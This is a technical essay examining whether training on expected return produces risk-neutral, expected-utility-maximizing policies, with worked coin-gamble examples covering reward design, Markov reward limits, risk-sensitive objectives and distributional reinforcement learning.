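# Whether training on expected return produces policies that maximize expected utility

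## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by trial and error. The system acts, a program or a person scores the results with numbers called rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that it collects more reward in later attempts. Developers use it to train robots and game-playing programs, and as one stage in making large language models. Its aim is usually described as maximizing expected return, the average total reward the system would collect over many attempts.

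Economists and philosophers use a similar phrase, "maximizes expected utility", for something else. An agent does this if its choices between uncertain prospects follow the average of some number attached to each outcome. Because the two ideas share a mathematical form, it is easy to infer that a system trained to maximize expected return also maximizes expected utility, and so will take any gamble with a high enough average, even one that will probably leave it with nothing. The conclusion matters in practice because, as Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) points out, an AI system with that attitude to resources would turn down almost half the universe for an even chance of seizing all of it.

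### Where the inference appears

Few authors write out every step of the argument, but several come close. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) observe that many researchers design agents by encoding the desired behaviour in an objective function that the agents must optimize in expectation, and that these researchers thereby rely on subjective expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of choice under uncertainty. They add that a perfectly rational agent of this kind ignores the variance of utility and treats two actions as equal whenever their average utilities are equal. They propose an alternative to that theory, so their remarks describe how designers think and do not establish what a trained network does.

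*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) comes nearer to a claim about the finished system. It describes training as optimizing the AI to maximize "the expected sum of (discounted) rewards it will receive in the future". Three sentences later, it describes training as a search for a policy that maximizes "the rewards the AI expects in the future". The first phrase refers to a mathematical average over what might happen, while the second, read literally, refers to a forecast the AI makes. The passage treats the two as the same.

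Some formal work uses the inference as a modelling assumption. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) model a trained agent's choice in a new situation as the optimal choice for some reward function compatible with its training. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates this model as one in which agents learn a reward function in training and then act to maximize expected discounted reward.

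Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* examines an argument for a similar conclusion that does not depend on the training objective. The argument is that highly capable AI systems will behave as if they maximized expected utility, since other patterns of choice would leave them open to exploitation. It starts from what a system can do, so the inference from how developers trained the system needs separate support.

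### Policy, return and expected return

A policy is the rule that maps what a system has observed to its next action. In current systems the rule is usually a neural network, and training changes the network's parameters. An episode is one attempt at a task from start to finish, such as a single game or a single mathematics problem. The return, written G, is the sum of the rewards in one episode:

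G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ equal to 1, all rewards count equally. The environment is random, and often the policy is too, so the same policy produces different returns in different episodes. Its expected return, E[G], is the probability-weighted average of those returns.

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) uses the heading "Risk-Neutral RL" for the standard problem of finding the policy with the largest expected discounted sum of rewards. *R2L* (2025) calls maximizing expected return "risk-neutral control". Expected return does not measure spread, so, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, two actions can have the same expected return and very different risk profiles. Both labels describe the objective, and whether they also describe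 the trained policy is a separate question.

Suppose a policy must press one of two buttons. Safe pays 40 coins, and Risky pays either 100 coins or nothing, with equal chance. (Forethought uses the same numbers with dollars.) If the trainer gives one unit of reward per coin and the episode ends after one press, always pressing Safe has an expected return of 40, and always pressing Risky has an expected return of 50. Risky therefore ranks higher under the training objective, even though half of its episodes end with nothing. According to the inference, the trained system will press Risky and keep accepting gambles of the same kind when the prizes and stakes change.

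### Utility and attitudes to risk

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. To find the expected utility of an action, one multiplies the utility of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, write this as

EU(A) = Σ u(A|Sᵢ) p(Sᵢ)

where the Sᵢ are the possible states of the world. An expected-utility maximizer is an agent whose choices between gambles can be represented as maximizing the expectation of one fixed utility function. The definition concerns the pattern of the choices. An agent can satisfy it without calculating anything.

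An agent is risk-neutral in some quantity X if it is indifferent between gambles with the same average amount of X. It is risk-averse in X if it prefers the less spread-out of two such gambles. Clatterbuck and colleagues use two coin flips to show how much spread a risk-neutral agent disregards. In the first, the agent wins 10 units of a currency or loses 1. In the second, it wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both average a gain of 4.5, so an agent that is risk-neutral in the currency has no preference between them.

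A claim about an agent's risk attitude has to name the quantity, because the same agent can be risk-neutral in one quantity and risk-averse in another. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its coins. Safe gives it a utility of about 6.3, while Risky gives it 10 or 0, an average of 5, so it presses Safe. It would accept any sure payment above 25 coins in place of Risky. This agent maximizes expected utility, and it is risk-averse in coins but risk-neutral in the square root of coins. *Human Control* (2023) similarly notes that someone who is risk-averse in U may be risk-neutral in log U.

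Writers who discuss risk neutrality without naming the quantity it applies to can seem to disagree about expected utility theory. Clatterbuck and colleagues state that maximizing expected utility requires strict risk neutrality. This is true of utility by definition. They add in footnotes that their example bets pay out in utility or in something with constant marginal value, and that expected utility theory can capture risk aversion, though they prefer to treat attitudes to risk separately. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) explain why one might want to separate them. A person who chooses a small sure sum over a small chance of a large one may dislike uncertainty, or she may have no use for the large sum.

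So even if the premise about expected utility is true, the conclusion about gambles does not follow. The square-root agent presses Safe at the stated prizes, but it would switch to Risky if the top prize rose above 160 coins. An agent whose utility levels off may never switch. Forethought's main example is the function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is wealth and utility never reaches 1. If wealth is measured in coins and starts at zero, an agent with this function prefers 70 coins for certain to an even chance of any number of coins, however high the gamble's average payout. The sure payment has a utility just above 0.5, and the gamble's expected utility is always below 0.5.

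### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The standard justification for using utility functions is a theorem in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). It assumes that an agent's preferences between gambles with known probabilities meet four axioms. Completeness requires that, of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Continuity requires that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it is indifferent between B and some mixture of A and C. Independence requires that its preference between two gambles stay the same when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble. For example, an agent that prefers Safe to Risky must also prefer a one-in-ten chance of playing Safe to a one-in-ten chance of playing Risky, with nothing otherwise. If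 the preferences meet all four axioms, there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has higher expected u, and this function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The theorem does not restrict how utility varies with coins, so Forethought's risk-averse agents meet the axioms, as risk-neutral ones do. The theorem also gives no reason to think that a particular training method produces preferences that meet the axioms.

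### Three places where an expectation can occur

Much of the inference's appeal comes from using the word "expected" for three different things.

One is the average in the trainer's objective, E[G]. The training algorithm uses sampled episodes to estimate how changes to the policy would affect E[G], and changes the parameters accordingly. The policy doesn't need access to this average. In the coin example, a policy that stores only the instruction "press Risky" achieves the highest possible expected return without containing any probabilities.

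Another average appears in an outside observer's description of the system's choices. Ortega and colleagues distinguish describing an agent by what it does in every contingency from describing it by an objective for which its policy is the best solution. Both descriptions can fit the same policy. The second gives an observer a compact and perhaps useful summary of behaviour, but it does not show how the system arrives at its choices.

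Finally, the policy itself may compute an average. It would then represent the prizes and the odds, multiply each prize by its odds, add the results for each option, and compare the totals. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines an "RL agent" in this way, as one that has beliefs about the states that follow each action and the rewards that come with each state, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The definition stipulates this for an ideal agent, but whether a trained network does the same is an empirical question. The answer may be yes. Mikaelson and colleagues argue from patterns of choice that newer language models increasingly use expected-value maximization as a decision procedure, meaning the computation that produces the choice. Such a procedure could also come from something other than reward, since a language model could learn to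 copy the worked calculations in textbooks from predicting text alone.

### Why an unrestricted utility description is empty

Without some restriction on the utility function, any policy can be described from the outside as maximizing expected utility. Suppose the outcomes are complete histories of observations and actions. For any deterministic policy, we can assign a utility of 1 to every history in which each action is the one the policy would have chosen, and 0 to every other history. The policy then obtains a utility of 1 with certainty, the maximum possible. This works for a robot that only twitches and for an agent that presses Safe on Mondays and Risky on Tuesdays. If the policy randomizes, we can assign 1 to the histories in which every action had a nonzero chance under that policy, and it is still optimal, though tied with others. Ortega and colleagues note in a footnote that for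 any policy, one can construct an objective that it optimizes, so "optimal" has meaning only relative to an objective.

The claim rules out some behaviour once one limits what utility may depend on. Yass (2024), in *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, notes that utility functions are usually defined over outcomes or histories, then defines one over the quantity of resources an agent controls. The best-known example of behaviour that such a limit rules out comes from the economist Maurice Allais, and Clatterbuck and colleagues use it to show that people are not expected-utility maximizers. Offered $1 million for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, most people take the certain million. Offered an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million, most choose the chance of $5 million. If the utility of nothing is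 0, the first choice implies that 0.11·u($1 million) > 0.10·u($5 million), and the second implies the reverse.

No utility function over money fits both choices. A utility function over histories can, because it can assign lower utility to getting nothing after refusing a certain million than to getting nothing after losing a long shot. So the claim that a trained system maximizes expected utility predicts something about gambles only if the utility function is defined over a specified quantity, such as coins or return, and stays the same from one choice to the next.

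### What has to hold

To get from a trainer who rewarded coins to a system that accepts risky gambles in general, one needs each of the following.

1. The optimum is as claimed. The policy with the highest expected return must itself be risk-neutral in the quantity at issue, whether that is return, coins or resources.
2. The algorithm aims at that optimum. The updates that developers actually run must push the policy toward the highest E[G], and not toward some related quantity with a different best policy.
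3. The policy pursues what the trainer rewarded. A system that presses Risky because that button was always on the left has earned the same reward as one that wants coins.
4. Its attitude to risk carries over to new situations, including larger stakes, other kinds of prize and choices that it will face only once.
5. It computes expectations, or does something that gives the same answers for gambles it has never met. A stored habit of pressing Risky would match the averages in training and give no guidance about what the system does when Risky pays 70 coins or nothing.

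## What the policy with the highest expected return would choose

If training works perfectly, it finds the policy with the highest expected return. That policy is risk-neutral in return, which follows from the definition of an average. Its attitude to risk in coins, however, depends on how the trainer converts coins into reward.

### Why the best policy is risk-neutral in return

A trajectory is the complete sequence of states and actions in one episode, where a state is the situation the policy faces at a given step. Write π(a|s) for the probability that policy π takes action a in state s, and p(s′|s,a) for the probability that the environment then moves to state s′. Multiplying these together gives the probability of a whole trajectory τ:

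P(τ) = p(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · p(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · …

Expected return is the sum, over all trajectories, of each trajectory's probability times its return:

E[G] = Σ P(τ) G(τ)

Expected return is linear in the probabilities of the possible returns. Moving one percentage point of probability from a return of 0 to a return of 10 raises it by 0.1, and so does moving one percentage point from a return of 90 to a return of 100. A risk-averse person would value the first change more, because it improves a bad outcome. Under expected return, two policies with the same average always rank equally, even if the returns of one vary much more.

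*Particle Value Functions* (Maddison, Lawson and colleagues, 2017) describes a family of objectives that rank policies by E[u(G)], where u is a utility function applied to the return G. If u is concave, meaning that each extra unit of return adds less utility than the one before, the best policy will give up some average return in exchange for certainty. If u(G) = G, the objective is expected return, and the best policy does not give up any average return.

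Expected return is linear in the probabilities of trajectories, but not in the policy's action probabilities, which multiply together along a trajectory. In an example from Maddison and colleagues, a policy acts twice and each time stays where it is with probability p. Its expected return is 1.5p² − 2p + 1, which equals 1 at p = 0, falls to its lowest point at p = 2/3, and rises again to 0.5 at p = 1. An algorithm that starts with p above 2/3 and improves the return in small steps will end at p = 1, the worse of the two peaks. This problem does not arise if we assume perfect optimization.

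### The Bellman equation

Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a learning agent as adjusting its policy to try to maximize expected discounted return from every time step onward. Many algorithms do this with an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s onward, and Q(s,a) the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Then

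Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

where r(s,a) is the immediate reward and the sum runs over possible next states. For the best policy, V(s′) is the highest Q available in s′.

For example, suppose that before it reaches the Safe and Risky buttons, a policy must choose between taking 45 coins, which ends the episode, and trying a door. The door opens four times in five and leads to the buttons. If it sticks, the episode ends with nothing. The trainer gives one unit of reward per coin and does not discount. Safe is worth 40 and Risky is worth 50, so reaching the buttons is worth 50. Trying the door is therefore worth 0.8 × 50 = 40, and the best policy takes the 45 coins. If the door always opened, trying it would be worth 50, so the best policy would give up 45 certain coins to press Risky, even though it would leave with nothing half the time.

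The calculation at the door uses only the room's average of 50 coins, so a room that always held exactly 50 coins would lead to the same choice. Each application of the equation replaces a spread of possible returns with its average, and the next application averages those averages. This gives the right answer because an average of averages, correctly weighted, is the overall average. For example, trying the sticking door yields 100 coins with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which averages 40 coins, the same as 0.8 × 50.

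### Four rewards for the same two buttons

How the best policy treats coins depends on the reward function. In the earlier example, the policy chooses once between the Safe button, which pays 40 coins, and the Risky button, which pays 100 coins or nothing with equal chance. The table gives the expected return of each button under four reward functions. The last column gives the best choice if Risky's top prize rises to 1,000 coins.

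| Reward | Safe | Risky | Best press | Best press if the top prize is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per coin | 40 | 50 | Risky | Risky |
| Square root of coins | 6.3 | 5 | Safe | Risky |
| 1 for at least 40 coins, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Safe | Safe |
| 1 for at least 60 coins, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Risky | Risky |

All four best policies maximize expected return and are risk-neutral in return, but only the policy for the first reward is risk-neutral in coins. Under the third reward, the best policy would choose 40 coins for certain over a 99% chance of a million. Under the fourth, it would choose a one-in-a-thousand chance of 60 coins over 59 for certain. The third and fourth rewards are binary, as is common in training reasoning models, so their expected return is the probability of passing the check.

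In a game with one choice, the reward function serves as a utility function over coins, and the trainer can give it any shape. To infer that a policy with the highest expected return would take enormous gambles, one must also assume that reward rises in proportion to the resource at stake. That may be true for a trading program rewarded with its profits, but it is not true for a system rewarded for reaching a threshold.

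An observer also cannot recover the reward from one choice. The first and fourth rewards favour the same button at both prizes in the table. But if Risky's top prize is 70, Risky averages 35 coins, so the first reward favours Safe while the fourth still favours Risky.

### Where the probabilities come from

In the economist's theory, an agent weights outcomes by its own beliefs. The probabilities in E[G] come from the training set-up instead. Maddison and colleagues define the expectation over every random element of the process, which means the environment's transitions and the policy's random choice of actions. These probabilities need not match anything the policy represents.

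On a machine where Risky pays out 30% of the time, Risky averages 30 coins against Safe's 40. The stored rule "press Risky" is no longer the best one there, though the policy contains no mistaken estimate of the odds.

Expected return averages over variation between training episodes in the same way. If Risky pays out 90% of the time on half of the training machines and 10% of the time on the other half, and the machines look identical, the best policy presses Risky on all of them, just as it would if each paid out 50% of the time. If a light marks the 90% machines, the best policy presses Risky when the light is on and Safe when it is off. A two-line rule could produce this behaviour, as could an agent that has learned what the light indicates.

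Expected return also leaves some choices entirely open. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that if two policies differ only in a state that neither reaches, no reward function can give them different values. In the sticking door example, the best policy takes the 45 coins and never sees the buttons, so it can contain any rule for the button room, including "press Safe", without lowering its expected return. Even perfect optimization determines a policy's choices only in situations that the policy reaches during training.

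### The reward hypothesis

The square-root reward worked because the game had one press. Most tasks have many steps, and trainers usually attach rewards to single steps. A reward function is Markov if it depends only on the current step, for example on the current state and action. Trainers can express only some goals as a sum of Markov rewards.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out the conditions a goal must meet for this to be true. They represented a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions.

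If the preference meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, there is a utility function u over histories whose expectation represents it. The trainer can then reward each step with the change in utility it brings:

reward for the new step = u(history including the step) − u(history before it)

Over an episode, these changes add up to the utility of the whole history minus a constant. So the four axioms are enough, as long as the reward at each step can depend on everything that came before.

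For Markov rewards, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step, and let t·A be the distribution A with that step placed before every history in it. Expressed in utilities, the axiom requires that each step t have a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

Their theorem is that a preference meets all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for which

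u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

for every history h, where the expectation of u represents the preference and the empty history has a utility of 0. The recursion has the same form as the Bellman equation, except that the discount may vary from step to step.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) had already added axioms to von Neumann and Morgenstern's for the same purpose. One of them, the memoryless axiom, requires that A be at least as good as B exactly when t·A is at least as good as t·B. Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the original four axioms, the memoryless axiom is equivalent to their own axiom with discounts above 1 allowed. An earlier event may therefore change how much is at stake in a later choice, but not which option is better.

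This theorem concerns which goals someone could give a reward-maximizing learner. Bowling and colleagues apply it both to an agent's own goals and to those of a designer who supplies the reward. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, it does not establish what preferences a trained system has.

### A task that no Markov reward expresses

Abel and colleagues looked for tasks that fall outside these limits. They considered three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each, they proved that in at least one environment there is a task that no Markov reward can express. The result covers environments with finitely many states and actions, where policies and rewards are deterministic.

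Their main example has two states and two actions, and the agent must take each action in exactly one state. Imagine a robot that packs two lunch boxes and must put an apple in one and a pear in the other, in either order. Let r₁ be the reward for what goes into the first box and r₂ the reward for what goes into the second. The two acceptable trajectories have returns

r₁(apple) + γr₂(pear) and r₁(pear) + γr₂(apple)

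and the two unacceptable ones have returns

r₁(apple) + γr₂(apple) and r₁(pear) + γr₂(pear)

The two acceptable returns add up to the same total as the two unacceptable ones, so they cannot both be higher than both unacceptable returns. To rank them that way, the reward for the second box would have to depend on what went into the first, and a Markov reward can do that only if the state records it.

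To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each configuration. In nearly every configuration, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. So the lunch-box case is not isolated, though random sets of policies may not resemble the tasks developers care about. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) reports that several reward signals used together can characterize any set of non-randomizing policies.

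The difficulty also depends on how much the designer requires. If she is content with one acceptable policy, say apple first and pear second, she can give a reward of 1 for each of those actions and 0 for anything else. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that this works for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. They prefer a stricter standard, under which the reward must rank all policies correctly, because real training seldom finds the best policy and so the ranking of the others matters. That reason does not apply if optimization is perfect, so the limits of Markov rewards then matter mainly when the designer wants a policy whose choices depend on the past.

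### Risk aversion over a total

Risk aversion over a total is often a preference of that sort. Suppose an episode has two presses, and the trainer wants a policy that maximizes the expected square root of the coins won over both. After winning nothing on the first press, the policy should press Safe, which gives a utility of 6.3, compared with an average of 5 for Risky. After winning 100, it should press Risky, because Safe would bring the total to 140 coins and the utility to 11.8, while Risky would bring the total to 200 or leave it at 100, for an average utility of 12.1. The best plan is to press Risky first, then Risky again after a win or Safe after a loss.

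Rewarding each press with the square root of its own coins does not produce this plan, because Safe then has the higher expected reward on both presses. No other reward per press matches the intended utility, even if the first press has reward function f and the second has a different one, g. A match would require f(0) + g(0) = 0 for winning nothing twice, and f(40) + g(0) = f(0) + g(40) = 6.3 for winning 40 coins on only one press. Then f(40) + g(40) would be about 12.6, but the intended utility of 80 coins is the square root of 80, about 8.9. Adding a constant to the utility or rescaling it does not remove the mismatch.

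Skalse and Abate prove a general version. If two Markov reward functions have the same discount factor, of at least 0.5, and their returns rank every infinite sequence of states and actions in the same order, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So if a reward function distinguishes between policies, no second Markov reward function with that discount factor can have a return equal to the logarithm, a fractional power or an exponential utility of the first one's return. They do not know whether the result needs the condition on the discount factor, but they note that practitioners nearly always use a factor above 0.5.

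Two features of this theorem limit its reach. The first is its fixed discount factor. Bowling and colleagues let the discount vary with each step, which allows one form of risk aversion. Take Forethought's function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), applied to total coins won. It meets the fifth axiom if winning c coins earns a reward of 1 − e^(−0.01c) and multiplies the weight of all later rewards by e^(−0.01c). Winning 40 coins twice then gives 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.55, which is the utility of 80 coins. The function meets the axiom because, as Maddison and colleagues note, exponential utilities lead to the same decision whatever the agent has accumulated so far. An agent with this utility function presses Safe both times. The square root fails the axiom because an agent with that utility function would choose differently depending on its past winnings.

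The theorem also covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including those that the environment makes impossible. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that in a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, a Markov reward can produce any transformation of the return. The one-press game has this shape, which is why the square-root reward worked there. They give the exception little weight because the trainer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would not produce the same behaviour in a different one. Abel and colleagues prove a related result: a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function works in all of them.

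That objection is strong when the trainer knows little about the environment. It is weaker when the missing information is a running total, which a trainer who hands out rewards can easily keep. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) add such a total to the state and call it the stock. A policy that sees the stock can optimize many objectives that a policy seeing only the original state cannot. The paper also shows how to turn such problems into ordinary expected-return problems by redesigning the reward.

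In the two-press game, the trainer would show the policy its winnings so far and reward each press with the increase in the square root of total coins. A first Safe press would earn a reward of 6.3, and a second only 2.6. An ordinary algorithm that maximized expected return would then find the plan described above. Its policy would be risk-neutral about return but risk-averse about total coins.

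## Risk-sensitive and distributional reinforcement learning

A trainer who wants a cautious policy can reshape the reward, as in the two-press game. She can also keep the reward at one unit per coin and replace the average in the training objective with another summary of the return distribution (the possible returns and their probabilities). Some algorithms separate a system's predictions about its returns from the rule for choosing actions, so the same predictions can produce cautious or bold behaviour depending on the rule.

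### Exponential utility

In 1972 Ronald Howard and James Matheson studied an objective based on exponential utility. It replaces E[G] with

(1/b) log E[exp(bG)]

where the trainer picks the number b. Maddison and colleagues interpret the result as the smallest certain return that the agent would accept in exchange for giving up the episode.

When b = −0.01, Safe has a value of 40 because it always returns 40. For Risky, exp(bG) is 0.368 after a win and 1 after a loss, which averages 0.684. The logarithm of 0.684 is −0.380, and dividing by b gives Risky a value of 38.0. Safe therefore ranks above Risky, even though Risky's average return is 50.

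At b = 0 the formula divides zero by zero, but as b approaches 0 its value approaches the expected return. For b near 0 it is roughly

E[G] + (b/2) Var(G)

where Var(G) is the variance of the return. Risky's variance is 2,500, so the approximation gives 37.5 at b = −0.01, close to the exact value. A negative b penalizes spread and a positive b rewards it. At b = 0.01, for instance, Risky is worth 62. As b falls without limit, the value approaches the worst possible return, and as b rises without limit, it approaches the best. Expected return is one point on this scale.

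An agent that optimizes this objective still maximizes expected utility. For negative b, the objective ranks policies exactly as E[−exp(bG)] does, because the logarithm and the division only convert expected utility back into units of return. With b = −0.01 and one unit of reward per coin, the utility function is Forethought's 1 − e^(−0.01w), apart from a constant. The agent is risk-averse in return, and how averse it is depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward affects the exponential objective's ranking of policies in the same way as doubling b, but doesn't change their ranking by expected return.

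A trainer may choose a nonzero b even if she cares only about the average. In the earlier example with two peaks, Maddison and colleagues show that as b increases, small improvements lead to the better peak from more starting points, and eventually from every starting point. They also trained policies on Cliffworld, a small grid task, using an approximation to the exponential objective. Policies trained with higher b explored more widely and eventually solved the task. No run with b = 0 solved it, even with 64 agents.

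### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. At α = 1 it equals expected return. At α = 0.8, Safe has a CVaR of 40 coins. The worst 80% of Risky's episodes are the 50% that end with nothing and another 30% that end with 100 coins, so its CVaR is (0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 100) / 0.8 = 37.5. Safe has the higher CVaR whenever α is below 5/6.

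In general, no fixed utility function over return reproduces these rankings, because CVaR can violate the independence axiom. Ávila Pires and colleagues give a small example, and the two buttons provide another. At α = 0.5, Safe is worth 40 and Risky is worth 0, since Risky's worst half consists entirely of losses. Now suppose the agent first tosses a coin, winning 100 coins on heads and getting the result of its chosen button on tails. Choosing Safe gives 40 or 100 coins, and the worst half averages 40. Choosing Risky gives nothing a quarter of the time and 100 coins otherwise, so the worst half averages 50. Mixing both buttons with the same prize reverses their ranking, which violates independence.

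CVaR is nevertheless close to an expected utility. It equals the largest value, over all thresholds k, of

k − (1/α) E[max(k − G, 0)]

For a fixed threshold k, this expression ranks policies by an expected utility that counts only shortfalls below k. But the best threshold depends on the gambles available. Within a single environment, the policy with the highest CVaR therefore also maximizes the expectation of some utility function, but that function may differ in another environment. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) studies a family of objectives with this structure, including exponential utility, CVaR and a mean-variance criterion.

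### Prospect theory

Cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe human choices, departs from expected utility in a different way. Lepel and Barakat (2025), in *A Prospect-Theoretic Policy Gradient Algorithm for Behavioral Alignment in Reinforcement Learning*, use it as a training objective. It has three parts:

- a reference point, which separates gains from losses;
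- a utility function, which typically flattens as gains or losses grow and counts losses more heavily;
- a weighting function, which typically exaggerates small probabilities and shrinks large ones.

Lepel and Barakat's running example uses a utility function that assigns x^0.88 to a gain of x and −2.25 × x^0.88 to a loss of x. One common weighting function turns a probability p into p^η / (p^η + (1 − p)^η)^(1/η). With η = 0.71, a probability of 0.5 becomes about 0.46.

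The better option depends on the reference point, even when the coins and the odds stay the same. If the reference point is zero coins, Safe is worth 25.7 and Risky is worth 26.5, so Risky is slightly better. If the reference point is 40 coins, Safe is worth 0. Risky becomes a gamble between gaining 60 and losing 40, which is worth −9.7, so Safe is better.

With a fixed reference point and undistorted probabilities, this is an expected utility with an unusually shaped utility function. Distorting the probabilities generally means it is no longer an expected utility, and randomizing can then increase its value. Suppose utility equals coins, the reference point is zero, and the weighting function replaces each probability with its square root. A guaranteed 50 coins has a value of 50, and so does a 25% chance of 100 coins. A policy that picks between these two options with equal probability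 has a 62.5% chance of at least 50 coins and a 12.5% chance of 100, so its value is 50 × √0.625 + 50 × √0.125, or about 57. Under expected utility, a random mixture of options is never worth more than the best of them. Lepel and Barakat prove that some problems with a prospect-theoretic objective have no optimal deterministic policy, even among policies that can use the whole history.

### Why a policy may need to know its past rewards

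The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so a policy that maximizes expected return can ignore rewards it has already collected, unless they help predict what comes next. CVaR is not additive in this way, so a policy that maximizes it may need to take past rewards into account. The table shows CVaR at α = 0.8 for two presses of the buttons.

| Plan | Total coins, with chances | CVaR at 0.8 |
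|---|---|---|
| Safe twice | 80 | 80 |
| Safe once and Risky once | 40 (50%), 140 (50%) | 77.5 |
| Risky twice | 0 (25%), 100 (50%), 200 (25%) | 75 |
| Risky, then Risky after a win or Safe after a loss | 40 (50%), 100 (25%), 200 (25%) | 68.75 |
| Risky, then Safe after a win or Risky after a loss | 0 (25%), 100 (25%), 140 (50%) | 83.75 |

The best plan depends on the result of the first press, but in the opposite way from the best plan for the square root of total coins. A policy that cannot observe its winnings can do no better than pressing Safe twice.

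The stock, the running total described earlier, supplies the missing information. After each reward r, Ávila Pires and colleagues update it from c to

c′ = (c + r) / γ

Dividing by the discount factor keeps the old total comparable with later rewards. Without discounting, the stock is its starting value plus all the reward so far. The starting value can set a target. In the two-press game, the best threshold for CVaR at 0.8 is 140 coins, so the stock starts at −140 and the objective is to minimize the average amount by which the stock ends below zero.

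If the first press wins 100 coins, the stock rises to −40. Safe then brings it to zero, while Risky leaves it at −40 half the time. If the first press loses, the stock stays at −140. Safe would then leave a guaranteed shortfall of 100, while Risky would leave a shortfall of either 140 or 40, which averages 90. The policy therefore presses Safe after a win and Risky after a loss, using only the current stock.

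Some utilities do not need the stock. Ávila Pires and colleagues cite a result that, in undiscounted tasks of limited length, step-by-step methods like those based on the Bellman equation can optimize only linear and exponential utilities if the state does not include the stock. Lepel and Barakat find that the same two families can be optimized by policies without memory when probabilities are undistorted. They prove that this does not hold in general when an objective combines a curved utility with distorted probabilities.

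The best plan in the table also conflicts with CVaR applied afresh after the first press. The plan requires Risky after a loss, but for a single press at α = 0.8, Safe is worth 40 and Risky only 37.5. An agent that reconsidered then, looking only at the remaining press, would abandon the plan. Mortensen and Talebi note that objectives defined on the total return can produce such inconsistencies. They study an alternative that applies the risk measure at every step to the return still to come, which preserves a form of the Bellman equation. In the two-press game, this leads the agent to press Safe both times. It can make agents more cautious, which may be desirable or excessive depending on the application. More caution also requires more data. For CVaR applied in this way, they prove that the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/α².

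### Learning the whole distribution and acting on its mean

All of these objectives depend on more than the average return, so an algorithm that predicts only averages cannot evaluate them directly. Distributional reinforcement learning predicts the whole return distribution. It uses a version of the Bellman equation without the averaging:

Z(s,a) has the same distribution as R + γ Z(s′,a′)

Here Z(s,a) is the random return whose average is Q(s,a), R is the immediate reward, and a′ is the next action. In the sticking door example, this version keeps both possible results of pressing Risky instead of averaging them, so trying the door has a 40% chance of 100 coins and a 60% chance of nothing.

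Bellemare, Dabney and Munos built an agent called C51 on this equation in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017). For each action, its neural network outputs probabilities for 51 evenly spaced returns between −10 and 10. To update them, the algorithm takes the predicted distribution for the next state and action, multiplies its returns by the discount factor, adds the reward, and redistributes the probabilities over the original 51 values.

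C51 nevertheless chooses actions by their mean return. For each action, it multiplies each of the 51 possible returns by its probability and adds the products. It then takes the action with the highest total, apart from occasional random moves for exploration. The spread of the distribution does not affect this comparison. Bellemare and colleagues left the use of the full distribution in choosing actions to future work. The network learned the probabilities, but C51's designers programmed the step that computes an expectation from them.

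On 57 Atari games, C51 achieved a mean score of 701% of a human baseline and a median of 178%. DQN, an earlier agent that learns only average returns, achieved 228% and 79%. Bellemare and colleagues call it surprising that learning the distribution helps an agent that chooses actions by their mean return. They suggest it helps because the network's predictions are approximate. In *Space Invaders*, for example, some actions fire the laser too early, which eventually loses the game. The predicted distribution represents losing and surviving as separate outcomes, whereas an average would combine them into a return that never occurs.

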